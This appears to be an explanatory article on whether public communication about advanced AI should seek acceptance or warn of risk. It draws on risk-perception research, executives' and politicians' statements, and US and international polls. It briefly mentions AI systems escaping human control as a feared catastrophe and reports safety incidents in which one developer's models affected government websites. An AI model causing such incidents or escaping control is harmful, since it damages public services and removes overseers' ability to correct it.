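# Public messaging about advanced AI, and whether it should aim to raise acceptance

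## What it means for the public to accept a risky technology

Public acceptance of a technology means that people approve of it, put up with it or use it. Governments and companies have tried to win acceptance for nuclear power, genetically modified food and other risky technologies, and some people in industry and government now want to do the same for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that some of the money and talent now devoted to finding and limiting AI's dangers would do more good if used to tell the public that the technology is acceptable. Whether to shift these resources depends on whether such messages change attitudes, whether the change lasts, whether it alters how companies build AI and how governments regulate it, and what safety work would go undone.

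Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems and the stronger ones that developers expect to build next. These systems write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision, unlike a spam filter or a route planner. Work on their dangers, or "risk work", consists of risk assessment and containment. Risk assessment is finding out what harm a system could cause, how likely it is and how severe. For example, testers might give volunteers with no training in biology either access to a model or only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets in planning the steps toward a dangerous virus. Containment limits what a system can do or reach, so that a failure does less harm. A developer can contain a programming agent by running it on an isolated machine with no internet connection and no passwords to anything else. The agent may still delete the wrong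 files, but only on that machine.

### Acceptance and acceptability

Acceptance is whether people accept a technology, which a poll or a sales figure can measure. Acceptability is a judgement about whether the technology's risks and benefits justify accepting it, whatever people currently think. The philosopher Behnam Taebi makes nearly the same distinction in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (2016). He counts a community as having accepted a technology even if it merely tolerates it, but argues that judging acceptability requires reflection on the moral issues that the technology raises.

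A planned uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana shows how a project can have acceptance without acceptability. Taebi recounts that the company asked local communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", and they did. The company had not told them that the plant would enrich uranium, which carries radiological risks, or given them a quantitative estimate of the danger. Their nominations therefore showed acceptance of something other than the planned plant. The company also consulted communities farther from the proposed sites without taking account of the people living closest to them.

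In 2006, about 62 percent of voters in Toowoomba, a city in drought-stricken Queensland, rejected a plan to add purified wastewater to the drinking supply. Windhoek, the capital of Namibia, had piped such water to its residents since 1968. If the engineers were right about the purification, the plan was acceptable on health grounds even though the public did not accept it. A vote in favour would not have settled whether the plan was ethically acceptable either. *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems*, which examined three projects to reuse wastewater as drinking water, concluded that even an ideal strategy for public participation cannot ensure that a project is ethically acceptable.

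Researchers do not reliably distinguish "acceptance" from "acceptability". Moesker, Pesch and Doorn (2024), in *Making sense of acceptance and acceptability*, reviewed widely cited work on energy technologies and found that many writers leave the terms undefined or use them interchangeably. In research on how products spread, "acceptance" can mean measurable use and "acceptability" the willingness to use, so both terms describe consumers. If acceptability just means willingness, a good advertising campaign makes a technology more acceptable without making any reactor or AI model safer. Moesker and colleagues also relay a warning that acceptance after a technology has arrived does not show that it was acceptable beforehand, since people put up with many outcomes they never wanted.

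More US adults use AI than approve of its expected effect on society. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. According to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026), 49 percent had used a chatbot, up from 33 percent in 2024, yet 40 percent expected AI to affect society for the worse and only 16 percent for the better. A company that measures "acceptance" by counting users could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from a pollster who asks about AI's effect on society.

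### Four things a communicator might want

People who talk to the public about a risky technology have different aims, and their wording does not always reveal which aim they have. Suppose a hospital plans to let an AI system decide which patients a doctor sees first. The hospital could inform patients about what the system does and how often it errs. This succeeds if they understand, even if more of them then object. The hospital could also try to reassure patients so that fewer object, while a patients' group could warn them so that more do. Or the hospital could consult patients before it buys anything, which only makes sense if their answers can change the decision.

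Acceptance messaging here means public communication judged by whether more people come to approve of or tolerate advanced AI. Warning messaging is judged by whether more people become concerned about AI or support restricting it. Both can use accurate facts, and they might be equally accurate. A message that leaves its audience better informed but more hostile to AI succeeds if the aim was to inform and fails if the aim was to win acceptance. Taebi objects on similar grounds to proposals to "use marketing methods" to get technologies successfully introduced, because they replace the question of why people do not accept a technology with the question of how to make sure that they do.

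### How safe is safe enough?

If public acceptance does not establish that a risk is acceptable, some other standard is needed, and researchers have tried two well-known ways of quantifying one. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr derived a standard from the risks people already live with. Starr assumed that society reaches acceptable balances of benefit and harm through trial, error and correction, so the death rates of long-established activities show how much risk people will bear for a given benefit. He estimated that conventional electricity caused about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station, a figure that could serve as a standard for nuclear plants. He also estimated that people tolerate risks roughly a thousand times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when they don't.

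This treats the risks people have accepted as acceptable, but a death rate can persist because nobody knew about it or because the people who bore it had no say. Starr saw part of the problem, noting that authorities or dogma can distort how much risk the public accepts from involuntary activities. The method is also hard to apply to advanced AI, because there is no long record of deaths from which to infer a standard, and trial and error can correct mistakes only if society can recover from them.

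In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly. Their 76 participants, members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands, judged 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Some rated the risk of each item and others its benefit, giving the lowest item a 10 and scaling the rest against it. Everyone then said whether each item's present risk was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. Dividing the perceived risk by that factor gives the acceptable risk:

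acceptable risk = perceived risk ÷ risk adjustment factor

If people rate the risk of motor vehicles at 50 and say that driving should be 7.9 times safer, the acceptable level is 50 ÷ 7.9, or about 6.3.

These participants' answers went against Starr's premise that existing risks reflect a balance society is satisfied with. In half of their judgements, they said an item should be safer. Present risk bore little relation to benefit, but acceptable risk did rise somewhat with benefit, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.42 in the two groups (1 would be a perfect relationship).

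Participants also rated each item on nine scales, such as how voluntary the risk is, how new it is, and how well science understands it. The scales clustered into two dimensions. Dread covers risks that feel catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level, while unknown risk covers those that are new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. In 1978, lack of choice was grouped with unknown risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study online with 75 Americans in *What makes risk acceptable* and found that it had moved closer to dread.

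Some of their average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, show how two technologies that both involve radiation can feel quite unlike each other:

| | Nuclear power | X-rays | Motor vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Involuntary (7 = involuntary) | 5.08 | 3.86 | 3.04 |
| Controllable by the person exposed (7 = controllable) | 2.19 | 3.52 | 4.41 |
| Familiar (7 = old) | 3.73 | 4.90 | 5.70 |
| Catastrophic (7 = kills many at once) | 5.97 | 2.01 | 4.10 |
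| Dreaded (7 = dread) | 5.28 | 2.49 | 2.56 |
| Overall perceived risk (lowest-rated item = 10) | 64 | 20 | 50 |

The order in which people ranked the 30 risks had barely changed in 35 years, but the link between acceptable risk and benefit did not reappear. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that participants rated handguns highest for perceived risk, at 77, yet on average wanted that risk left almost unchanged. Both samples were small, so the figures for single items deserve little weight. Still, the handgun result suggests that people don't always want to restrict what they think is dangerous, and that lowering perceived risk may not be the way to win approval.

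*Rating the Risks*, a follow-up from the same group of psychologists, reported that experts' risk ratings tracked yearly deaths so closely that the experts seemed to equate the two. Lay people's ratings followed deaths only moderately, and dread and lethality explained much of the rest. Part of the gap between the groups was about facts. Almost 40 percent of respondents gave answers implying that nuclear power would kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, whereas an official study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, a count that excludes later cancers. But part of the gap was a disagreement over what should count as risk, which better statistics cannot resolve.

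### Where advanced AI falls

AI was not among the 30 items, so where it falls on these dimensions is debatable. It probably sits toward the nuclear end on choice and control. In a June 2025 Pew survey, reported in The Verge Today's *Pew research Americans want AI out of their personal lives*, 57 percent of Americans believed they had little or no control over how AI is used in their lives, and 61 percent wanted more control. AI is also new, and the disasters that worry many researchers, such as an engineered pandemic or a system that escapes human control, would kill large numbers of people at once.

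AI may do worse than nuclear power ever did on how well science understands its risks. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants thought that science understood the risks of all 30 items well. But developers of advanced AI cannot fully explain why their models behave as they do, and specialists disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a 2021 review for the European Food Safety Authority, cites evidence that people do not worry seriously about a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, while most find one in a thousand unacceptable. There is no agreed estimate of the risk from advanced AI to compare with those figures.

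By contrast, people choose to use a chatbot that drafts letters, they can stop at any time, and few of them dread it. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, a 2026 study that applies Slovic's approach to AI, acknowledges that people may not see AI as a hazard at all. The word "AI" therefore covers both something close to a home appliance and something close to a reactor. Messages about the first may do little to improve opinions of the second, and a poll about "AI" in general won't separate opinions of the two.

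### How messages might work, and how to tell

Many campaigns for acceptance rest on what researchers call the deficit model, which assumes that people oppose a technology because they lack information and will accept it once informed. A company relies on this assumption when it expects worry to fade once people learn how a language model works. Roeser's *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* describes the attitude behind it: experts typically stress that the risks of technologies such as nuclear energy are negligible, and often accuse the public of being emotional, irrational and wary of objective information. The inflated estimates of nuclear deaths suggest that people do lack some information. But correcting them would not give anyone a choice about living near a reactor, and the model should be judged by what happened when governments and companies acted on it.

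Framing means presenting the same information so that some aspects of a subject stand out more than others. A hospital can report that its AI system catches 90 of every 100 tumours, or that it misses 10. Both statements are true and equivalent, but patients may well react to them differently.

Researchers test whether a message changes people's minds with a survey experiment, in which they give randomly chosen groups different messages and then compare their answers. Suppose 1,000 people read about AI in medicine and another 1,000 read about something unrelated. If 46 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second then approve of AI, the estimated effect is 6 percentage points, give or take about 4 for chance. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should otherwise be alike on average. Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues used this design to test whether headlines about AI wiping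 out humanity distract readers from the harm it does today. Nathalie Huber reported for the University of Zurich that readers remained aware of present harms.

It is much harder to tell whether a message changed people's views without randomly assigned groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on existential risk, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The median estimate of that risk, if AI development goes on unimpeded, rose from 50 percent before the talk to 70 percent after it. The talk may well have caused the rise, but without a comparison group it is hard to separate its effect from the effects of answering the same question twice or of some people leaving before the second survey. The audience was also not much like the general public, since its median estimate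 was already 50 percent before the talk.

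## The argument for spending on acceptance rather than on risk work

The argument for moving money from risk work into acceptance messaging has five premises:

1. Advanced AI will bring large benefits, such as new medicines.
2. Public fear delays those benefits.
3. The fear is greater than the real risk warrants.
4. Messages can reduce the fear.
5. An extra dollar spent on such messages does more good than an extra dollar spent on risk work.

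If all five premises are true, a funder who wants to do the most good should move at least some money from risk work to acceptance. Most supporters assert two or three of them and leave the rest implied.

Evidence could settle whether fear delays the benefits of AI and whether messages reduce that fear. The other premises depend on values as well as facts. How many lives AI-designed medicines will save is a factual question, but whether the benefits count as large also depends on how much it matters who receives them. Whether the fear is excessive depends both on the odds of a disaster and on how much worry a given risk deserves, which may be more if people did not choose the risk.

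The premise about the extra dollar requires comparing very different goods on a common scale. Suppose an AI system that reads hospital scans would prevent 1,200 deaths a year, and public opposition is holding it up. A $10 million campaign that got the system into use a month sooner would save 100 lives, or one for every $100,000. To compare that with risk work, a funder has to know what the same $10 million would have achieved there, perhaps by exposing a fault before patients relied on the system. For the most advanced AI, the funder must also decide how many lives saved this year are worth a slightly smaller chance of a catastrophe later, and two people who agree on every fact could still disagree about that.

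### Replacing risk work, managing backlash or adding messages

Calls for more acceptance messaging can mean at least three things. The most radical is replacing risk work with messaging. The case for this needs all five premises, and the premise about the extra dollar has to stay true as risk work shrinks. The first safety test of a new model probably reveals more than the hundredth, so moving the last million dollars out of risk work could be reckless even if moving the first million was wise.

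A more moderate proposal is to treat public backlash as a hazard and manage it alongside technical hazards such as cyberattacks and faulty models. This can make sense even if the public's fear is proportionate, because people with good reason to worry may still back a badly aimed law, such as a ban on new data centres that slows cancer screening as much as it slows anything dangerous.

Companies could also pay for messaging from their marketing budgets without cutting spending on risk work. They would then need to show only that messaging is worth its cost, not that it does more good than risk work.

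Nobody prominent appears to defend replacing risk work entirely with spending on acceptance. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, describes a position close to this, citing one writer who wanted experts to calm the public by playing down artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. But experts could do that without cutting any safety research.

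An earlier paper with the same title, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), discusses the belief that research on containing a highly capable AI is wasted effort because containment is impossible. This belief would support replacing risk work with messaging. According to the paper, nobody yet knows whether the problem is solvable, and finding out requires more research. The belief also undermines the rest of the argument for messaging, because the public has good reason to fear advanced AI if nobody can contain it.

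### Fear as an obstacle

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, treats backlash against AI as a hazard in its own right. On the *No Priors* podcast in January 2026, he said that "we've done a lot of damage" through respected people who tell a "doomer narrative" about the end of the world. TechSpot quotes him explaining that pessimism is "scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer". If he is right, fear of AI makes AI more dangerous. Huang called it "too simplistic" to reject either side's view entirely, but said that no company should ask governments for more AI regulation.

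As a critic pointed out in Gizmodo's *Jensen Huang Is Begging You to Stop Being So Negative About AI*, Huang did not explain how putting more money into AI would make anyone safer. Some spending does make a model both more useful and safer, such as work to stop it from inventing drug doses. But investors also pay for more capable systems, which can do more harm when they fail.

Fear has probably also not kept much money away. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly twice its revenue, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*. What investors would have spent without the warnings cannot be inferred from one company's budget, but a shortage of capital seems unlikely to cause long delays. Local opposition to data centres is a more likely cause, since a refused permit stops construction however much money the builder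 has.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has offered another explanation for slow progress. In a podcast in August 2026, he said he had wrongly expected much faster disruption after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, because the economy has "so much inertia". People keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. If habit causes most of the delay, most of the delay would remain even if a campaign removed all fear of AI. Altman also suggested that the slow pace would make the transition smoother, so some of the delay may be useful.

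### Fear as a marketing failure

Others say that the industry sells itself badly. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made this complaint to Axios in November 2026, after the US elections had shown growing hostility to AI and data centres. TechRadar's *Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits* quoted him as saying that the industry talks about "all the negatives without talking the positives", and reported his view that people are more likely to dwell on the negatives. This is an argument for adding positive messages, and Schmidt did not also call for cuts to risk work. In an older remark that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, he argued that fear of misuse was no reason not to invent the telephone, because one would build it and then look for a way to police misuse.

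Altman agrees about the marketing, saying that AI leaders had "not done a very good job" of explaining the technology. He also complained of builders who announce a 25 percent chance of destroying the world and then race ahead anyway. The investor Gavin Baker directed a similar complaint at Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who often speaks about AI's dangers. Baker argued that these warnings had fed the backlash and asked Amodei to advocate more positively for the industry, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Негативна реакція на ШІ є «фундаментально кризою довіри»*.

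The complaint in Washington is partly that AI executives talk too much. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported for Axios in October that even officials who favour AI wish AI founders would be quiet and build their products "safely". Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said the companies were "tripping over their own shoelaces in trying to sell the value of this". Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had written to Amodei objecting to his "panic-inducing commentary".

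Better advertising would not satisfy two Democrats in the same article, who have other grievances. Representative Ro Khanna of California said that people cannot trust billionaires to make the decisions that keep them safe. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wants his party to campaign against the industry's political money and to protect workers and children.

Trump administration officials also complained that they had heard too little about risk. They told Curi that Amodei had attended a gathering with the president in late September without disclosing safety incidents in which Anthropic's models affected government websites. Anthropic told officials about the incidents on October 8 and published a blog post soon afterwards. It says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews. So officials can be tired of predictions of catastrophe and still expect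 prompt notice of actual failures, which companies can give only if someone is looking for failures.

### Permission earned by results

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, thinks acceptance depends on what AI does for people. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said the industry would "quickly lose even the social permission" to spend scarce energy on AI unless it improved health, education, public services and business. As an example of a useful result, he described how a farmer in rural India used an early GPT model to deal with applications for farm subsidies in the local language (Digital Watch, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, 2026).

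If Schmidt's explanation is right, opinion should improve once companies describe the existing benefits better. If Nadella's is right, advertising will change little until people notice improvements in their own lives, and a company would do better to spend its money on the farmer's service than on a film about it.

Amodei's view is closer to Nadella's. Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, reported him saying that AI companies, including Anthropic, most deserve criticism for failing to keep their promises. In his reply to Baker, he denied that warnings were the main cause of the backlash and called it fundamentally a crisis of trust, in which ordinary people suspect companies and governments of finding new ways to fool them. Amodei has an interest in this explanation, since it shifts blame away from his own warnings. If he is right,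 though, AI companies are poorly placed to win people over, because people distrust them.

People may accept an AI system because it is useful, but its usefulness doesn't show that it is safe. A model that helps millions of farmers fill in forms could also help one person design a virus.

### Earlier worries about backlash

Even before ChatGPT, some people worried that public hostility could hold AI back. According to Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, IBM told the US Congress in 2017 that the real disaster would be to abandon or inhibit the technology before it reached its full potential. They also cite the researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who warned in 2019 that AI might meet the same kind of hostility as genetically modified crops.

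In 2017 and 2018, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge held four workshops with more than 150 experts, including scientists, journalists, politicians and people from business. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* warned that exaggerated hopes and fears might feed a misinformed debate, with significant consequences for AI research, funding and regulation. The warning was based on the participants' discussions and on lessons from nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change. The report did not measure how much funding or time had been lost because of fear.

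The project's leaders seem to have been undecided about what to do. The announcement of the Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) called for more varied portrayals of AI "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology", which is an acceptance aim. But the report itself rejected attempts to control public narratives as "neither achievable nor desirable". It recommended communicating uncertainty, drawing in a wider range of storytellers and creating spaces for public dialogue, all of which could leave people less confident in AI.

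In the workshops, how people felt about AI also seemed to depend on how much control they thought they would have over it. Control, or its loss, was a recurring theme in films about AI, according to an analysis of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, and members of the public raised the same concern in discussions with scientists. If control matters that much, giving patients the right to refuse an AI diagnosis might raise acceptance more than messaging such as friendlier robots on screen.

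### Objections and replies

The most direct objection is that people may understand AI well enough and dislike it anyway. Eric Hal Schwartz made this point against Schmidt in TechRadar, arguing that millions of people have used ChatGPT and Gemini and can appreciate the benefits while remaining unhappy. A supporter of messaging could reply that people who know chatbots well may know nothing about AI in drug research. That is probably true, but they may not know about AI's role in designing weapons either, so fuller information could push opinion in either direction. Polls on knowledge and attitudes can help settle this.

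Critics also point out that the people asking for acceptance profit from it. Gizmodo noted that Huang's wealth had grown by nearly $100 billion since the AI boom began. Huang has accused chief executives who ask for regulation of "advocating for themselves", and Gizmodo agrees that some companies talk about enormous risks to make their products seem powerful. Either side's financial motive is a reason to check its claims, but does not show that they are false.

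Listeners who know that a speaker profits from the technology may discount what he says, so his motive affects whether the message works. The Royal Society's project, in advice published in Robohub's *The stories we tell about technology*, recommended encouraging credible communicators who do not stand to gain personally from the technology. Huang, Schmidt and Altman would be poor choices by that standard.

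Another problem, according to Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, is that if the public hears an overwhelmingly positive account of AI and a system then harms people, the harm would look catastrophic and damage trust in the whole field. A possible reply is that companies can promote benefits without promising safety. In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) argues that companies should avoid the subject of safety in their marketing, because the word itself reminds people of danger. She cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against advertisements showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work. Pan Am broke with this habit in the 1980s by running a campaign to reassure passengers about security. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over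 Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

The airline comparison is a reason to add messages to risk work rather than replace risk work with them, because airlines that kept maintenance out of their advertisements still needed mechanics to do it. Silence about safety may also work better with holidaymakers than with other customers. Gioino reports that Amodei believes Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers, who have to answer for what the software does.

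### The mirror proposal

Some AI safety advocates also want to shift effort toward public messaging, but to alarm people rather than reassure them. Their argument has the same structure as Schmidt's. The possible harms are enormous, complacency makes them more likely, people worry too little about the worst of them, messaging can make people worry more, and an extra dollar does more good spent on messaging than on technical research or private meetings with officials. Anyone who demands evidence for the last two steps from Schmidt should demand it from these advocates too.

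Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for this shift on the grounds that customers, workers, investors and voters have more leverage over large companies than researchers who write technical papers. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a nonprofit that warns about AI, wants to "make unsafe AI bad for business". He would reach people through worries they already have, such as their children's use of chatbots or a data centre behind the local school. Akshyae Singh has set up an eight-week programme to train people to explain AI's dangers on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.

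Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, two of the best-known theorists of AI catastrophe, long treated persuading the general public as a distraction. They have since changed course. Soares has toured to promote their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and both men met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026. But none of these advocates calls for an end to technical research, so the mirror proposal also has no prominent defender who would replace that research entirely.

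There is little evidence that the shift would work. Transformer acknowledges there are no hard numbers showing that looking beyond the concerns of a small, uniform group would make AI regulation easier to pass. Singh complains that people in the field rarely try anything without concrete proof that it will work. Warning messages can also damage their senders' credibility. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted ways with Sherman little more than two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement, when clips surfaced of him saying the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording.

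Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement. He thinks AI safety's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could ruin both. He also expects that a movement built on data centres and child safety would drop the risk of human extinction, which he thinks should be its central concern. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will legislate on AI either way, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the law. They disagree mainly about whether experts can still get extinction risk into legislation without a popular movement behind them. Leicht admits he has no solution to the gap between the insiders and everyone else.

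## What the public thinks of AI, and how acceptance is measured

In a June 2026 Pew survey of 3,488 US adults, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in Pew's 2021 survey (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18 to 9 percent over the same period.

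Most of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, when concern went from 38 to 52 percent. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and prominent researchers and executives began issuing public warnings a few months later. Huang could blame the warnings and others could blame people's first experience of the products, since the timing fits both explanations.

Nationally, concern about AI has barely changed since 2023, but it rose from 42 to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64. A campaign that tracked only the national average would miss both changes.

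The wording was more or less the same over these years. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It randomizes the order of the first two answers so that neither benefits from being listed first. In 2021, however, Pew gave a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", so the comparison with that year is not exact.

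### How the question changes the answer

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five US surveys that recruited people at random. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the gap varied a lot.

Much of the variation comes from the answer choices that polls offer. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent of respondents chose the option that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Almost everyone picked a side in the October poll of 2,545 adults covered in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The table compares these results with a telephone poll of 1,397 adults from Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an online poll of 1,604 adult citizens by The Economist/YouGov (2026). The questions are shortened, the figures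 are percentages, and a dash means that almost everyone chose a side.

| Poll | Question | Favourable | Unfavourable | Both, neither or unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | More excited or more concerned about AI in daily life? | 9 | 52 | 37 |
| Gallup, May 2026 | Does AI do more good or more harm? | 9 | 39 | 52 |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | More good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | 34 | 55 | 11 |
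| ABC News, October 2026 | Good or bad for society? | 42 | 57 | – |
| ABC News, October 2026 | Good or bad for you personally? | 50 | 49 | – |
| The Economist/YouGov, May–June 2026 | Positive or negative impact on you personally? | 37 | 35 | 28 |

People can quote polls accurately and still reach opposite conclusions about American opinion of AI. They can cite the 57 percent in the ABC poll to argue that most Americans think badly of AI, or the 61 percent in Gallup's survey who think it does at least as much good as harm to argue the opposite.

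People also tend to think that AI is worse for society than for themselves. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 percent of employed respondents were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. YouGov (2026) has found that Americans are more positive about their own lives than about other people's on many other topics too. So whether a majority is against AI can depend on whether the pollster asks about "society" or "you".

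Poll results also depend on what the pollster calls the technology. In December 2025, Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters whether "AI programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America, and 41 percent said good and 40 percent said bad. About ten weeks later, an NBC News poll of another 1,000 registered voters found that 26 percent viewed AI positively and 46 percent negatively (Angelo, 2026, *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*). The dates and pollsters differ, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But a familiar chatbot is probably easier to like than "AI", which can bring job losses and weapons to mind.

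Including a "don't know" option in a poll can make it look as if opinion has changed. In a poll for The Economist on May 9–11, 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 2 percent thought it was too slow. In a poll three weeks later, 65 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly. But 12 percent answered "Don't know" in the later poll, while the earlier figures add up to 100 percent without a "don't know" group. Excluding the undecided, 74 percent chose "too quickly" in the later poll (65 of the remaining 88 percent). The share probably did not fall, but a campaign to raise acceptance that month could have claimed credit for the apparent drop.

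Different pollsters agree that most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63 percent in February, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that an AP-NORC poll put it at 64 percent in October. This agreement is reassuring because YouGov's result comes from a panel that anyone can join, and such panels sometimes give badly wrong results. Roser gives the example of an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 percent agreed.

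Polls on human extinction differ most of all:

- In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.
- In the ABC poll, 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI.
- In the later Economist/YouGov poll, 22 percent agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), everyone on Earth will die. Half disagreed and 28 percent were not sure.

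The same person could sound worried on the first question and calm on the other two without being inconsistent. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of extinction may well be very concerned without calling the risk high or believing that everyone will die. Supporters of warning messaging will quote the 73 percent, and supporters of acceptance messaging will quote the 22 percent.

### Weak opinions and strong ones

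Many people have not made up their minds about AI. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 65 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 65 percent also agreed that it "will open up new ways of doing things that we cannot even imagine", so at least 30 percent gave both answers. These views are compatible, but a message that reminds people of one could easily change how they answer the next question.

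Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asking about risks and benefits separately. About 49 percent chose one of the top two answers on a five-point scale for how risky AI would be for society, and 26 percent did so for how beneficial it would be. Half chose the middle answer on benefits, "somewhat beneficial". Thirty percent neither agreed nor disagreed that AI would make life worse for the average person.

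People who feel strongly about AI are mostly against it. In the ABC poll, 17 percent called it extremely bad for society and 2 percent extremely good. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38 percent were very concerned and 6 percent very excited. A campaign might therefore improve AI's poll numbers by winning over people with milder views, without changing the minds of those who feel strongly enough to attend a planning meeting.

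### Use, approval, tolerance and trust

More Americans are using AI, but they have not come to like it more. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent in Quinnipiac's polls, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent. Only 21 percent thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time. Some people may use AI because a teacher or employer expects it, and others because they find it useful despite its faults.

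Estimates of how many people use AI also depend on how use is defined. In a February 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) found that 63 percent of Americans had used AI but only 23 percent used it regularly.

Approval depends on what the AI is for. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that people were most open to AI that translates for patients and least open to AI that decides insurance claims. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with using AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30 percent were comfortable. Most wanted a human to check the AI's work. A poll question about "AI in healthcare" would average over these different uses.

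A company that wants to build a data centre needs the neighbours to tolerate it, because they can object whether or not they use chatbots. In Quinnipiac's poll, 65 percent opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24 percent supported one. When Quinnipiac offered opponents three reasons, 72 percent chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. An advertisement about new medicines won't do much for someone who is worried about the electricity bill. The list did not include fear of AI itself, so the poll can't show how much that matters.

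Trust in AI companies is lower than hope for the technology. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 48 percent ranked curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43 percent who trusted independent experts, according to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*. This gives some support to Amodei's view that the industry has a crisis of trust, although his own company ran the survey.

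Politicians might not make better messengers. When ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked which party would do a better job of handling AI, 49 percent answered neither.

Most people in Britain have a negative view of AI firms, though they dislike tobacco and gambling companies much more, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*. Those companies still have plenty of customers, so an industry can sell a lot even when the public thinks badly of it.

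### Attitudes in China and elsewhere

Worry about AI extends beyond rich English-speaking countries. In *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, Lippert (2026) reported a mix of concern and excitement across 37 countries, with pessimism about jobs and economic inequality.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7. Support was strong in all seven countries, and highest in China, the UK and the US.

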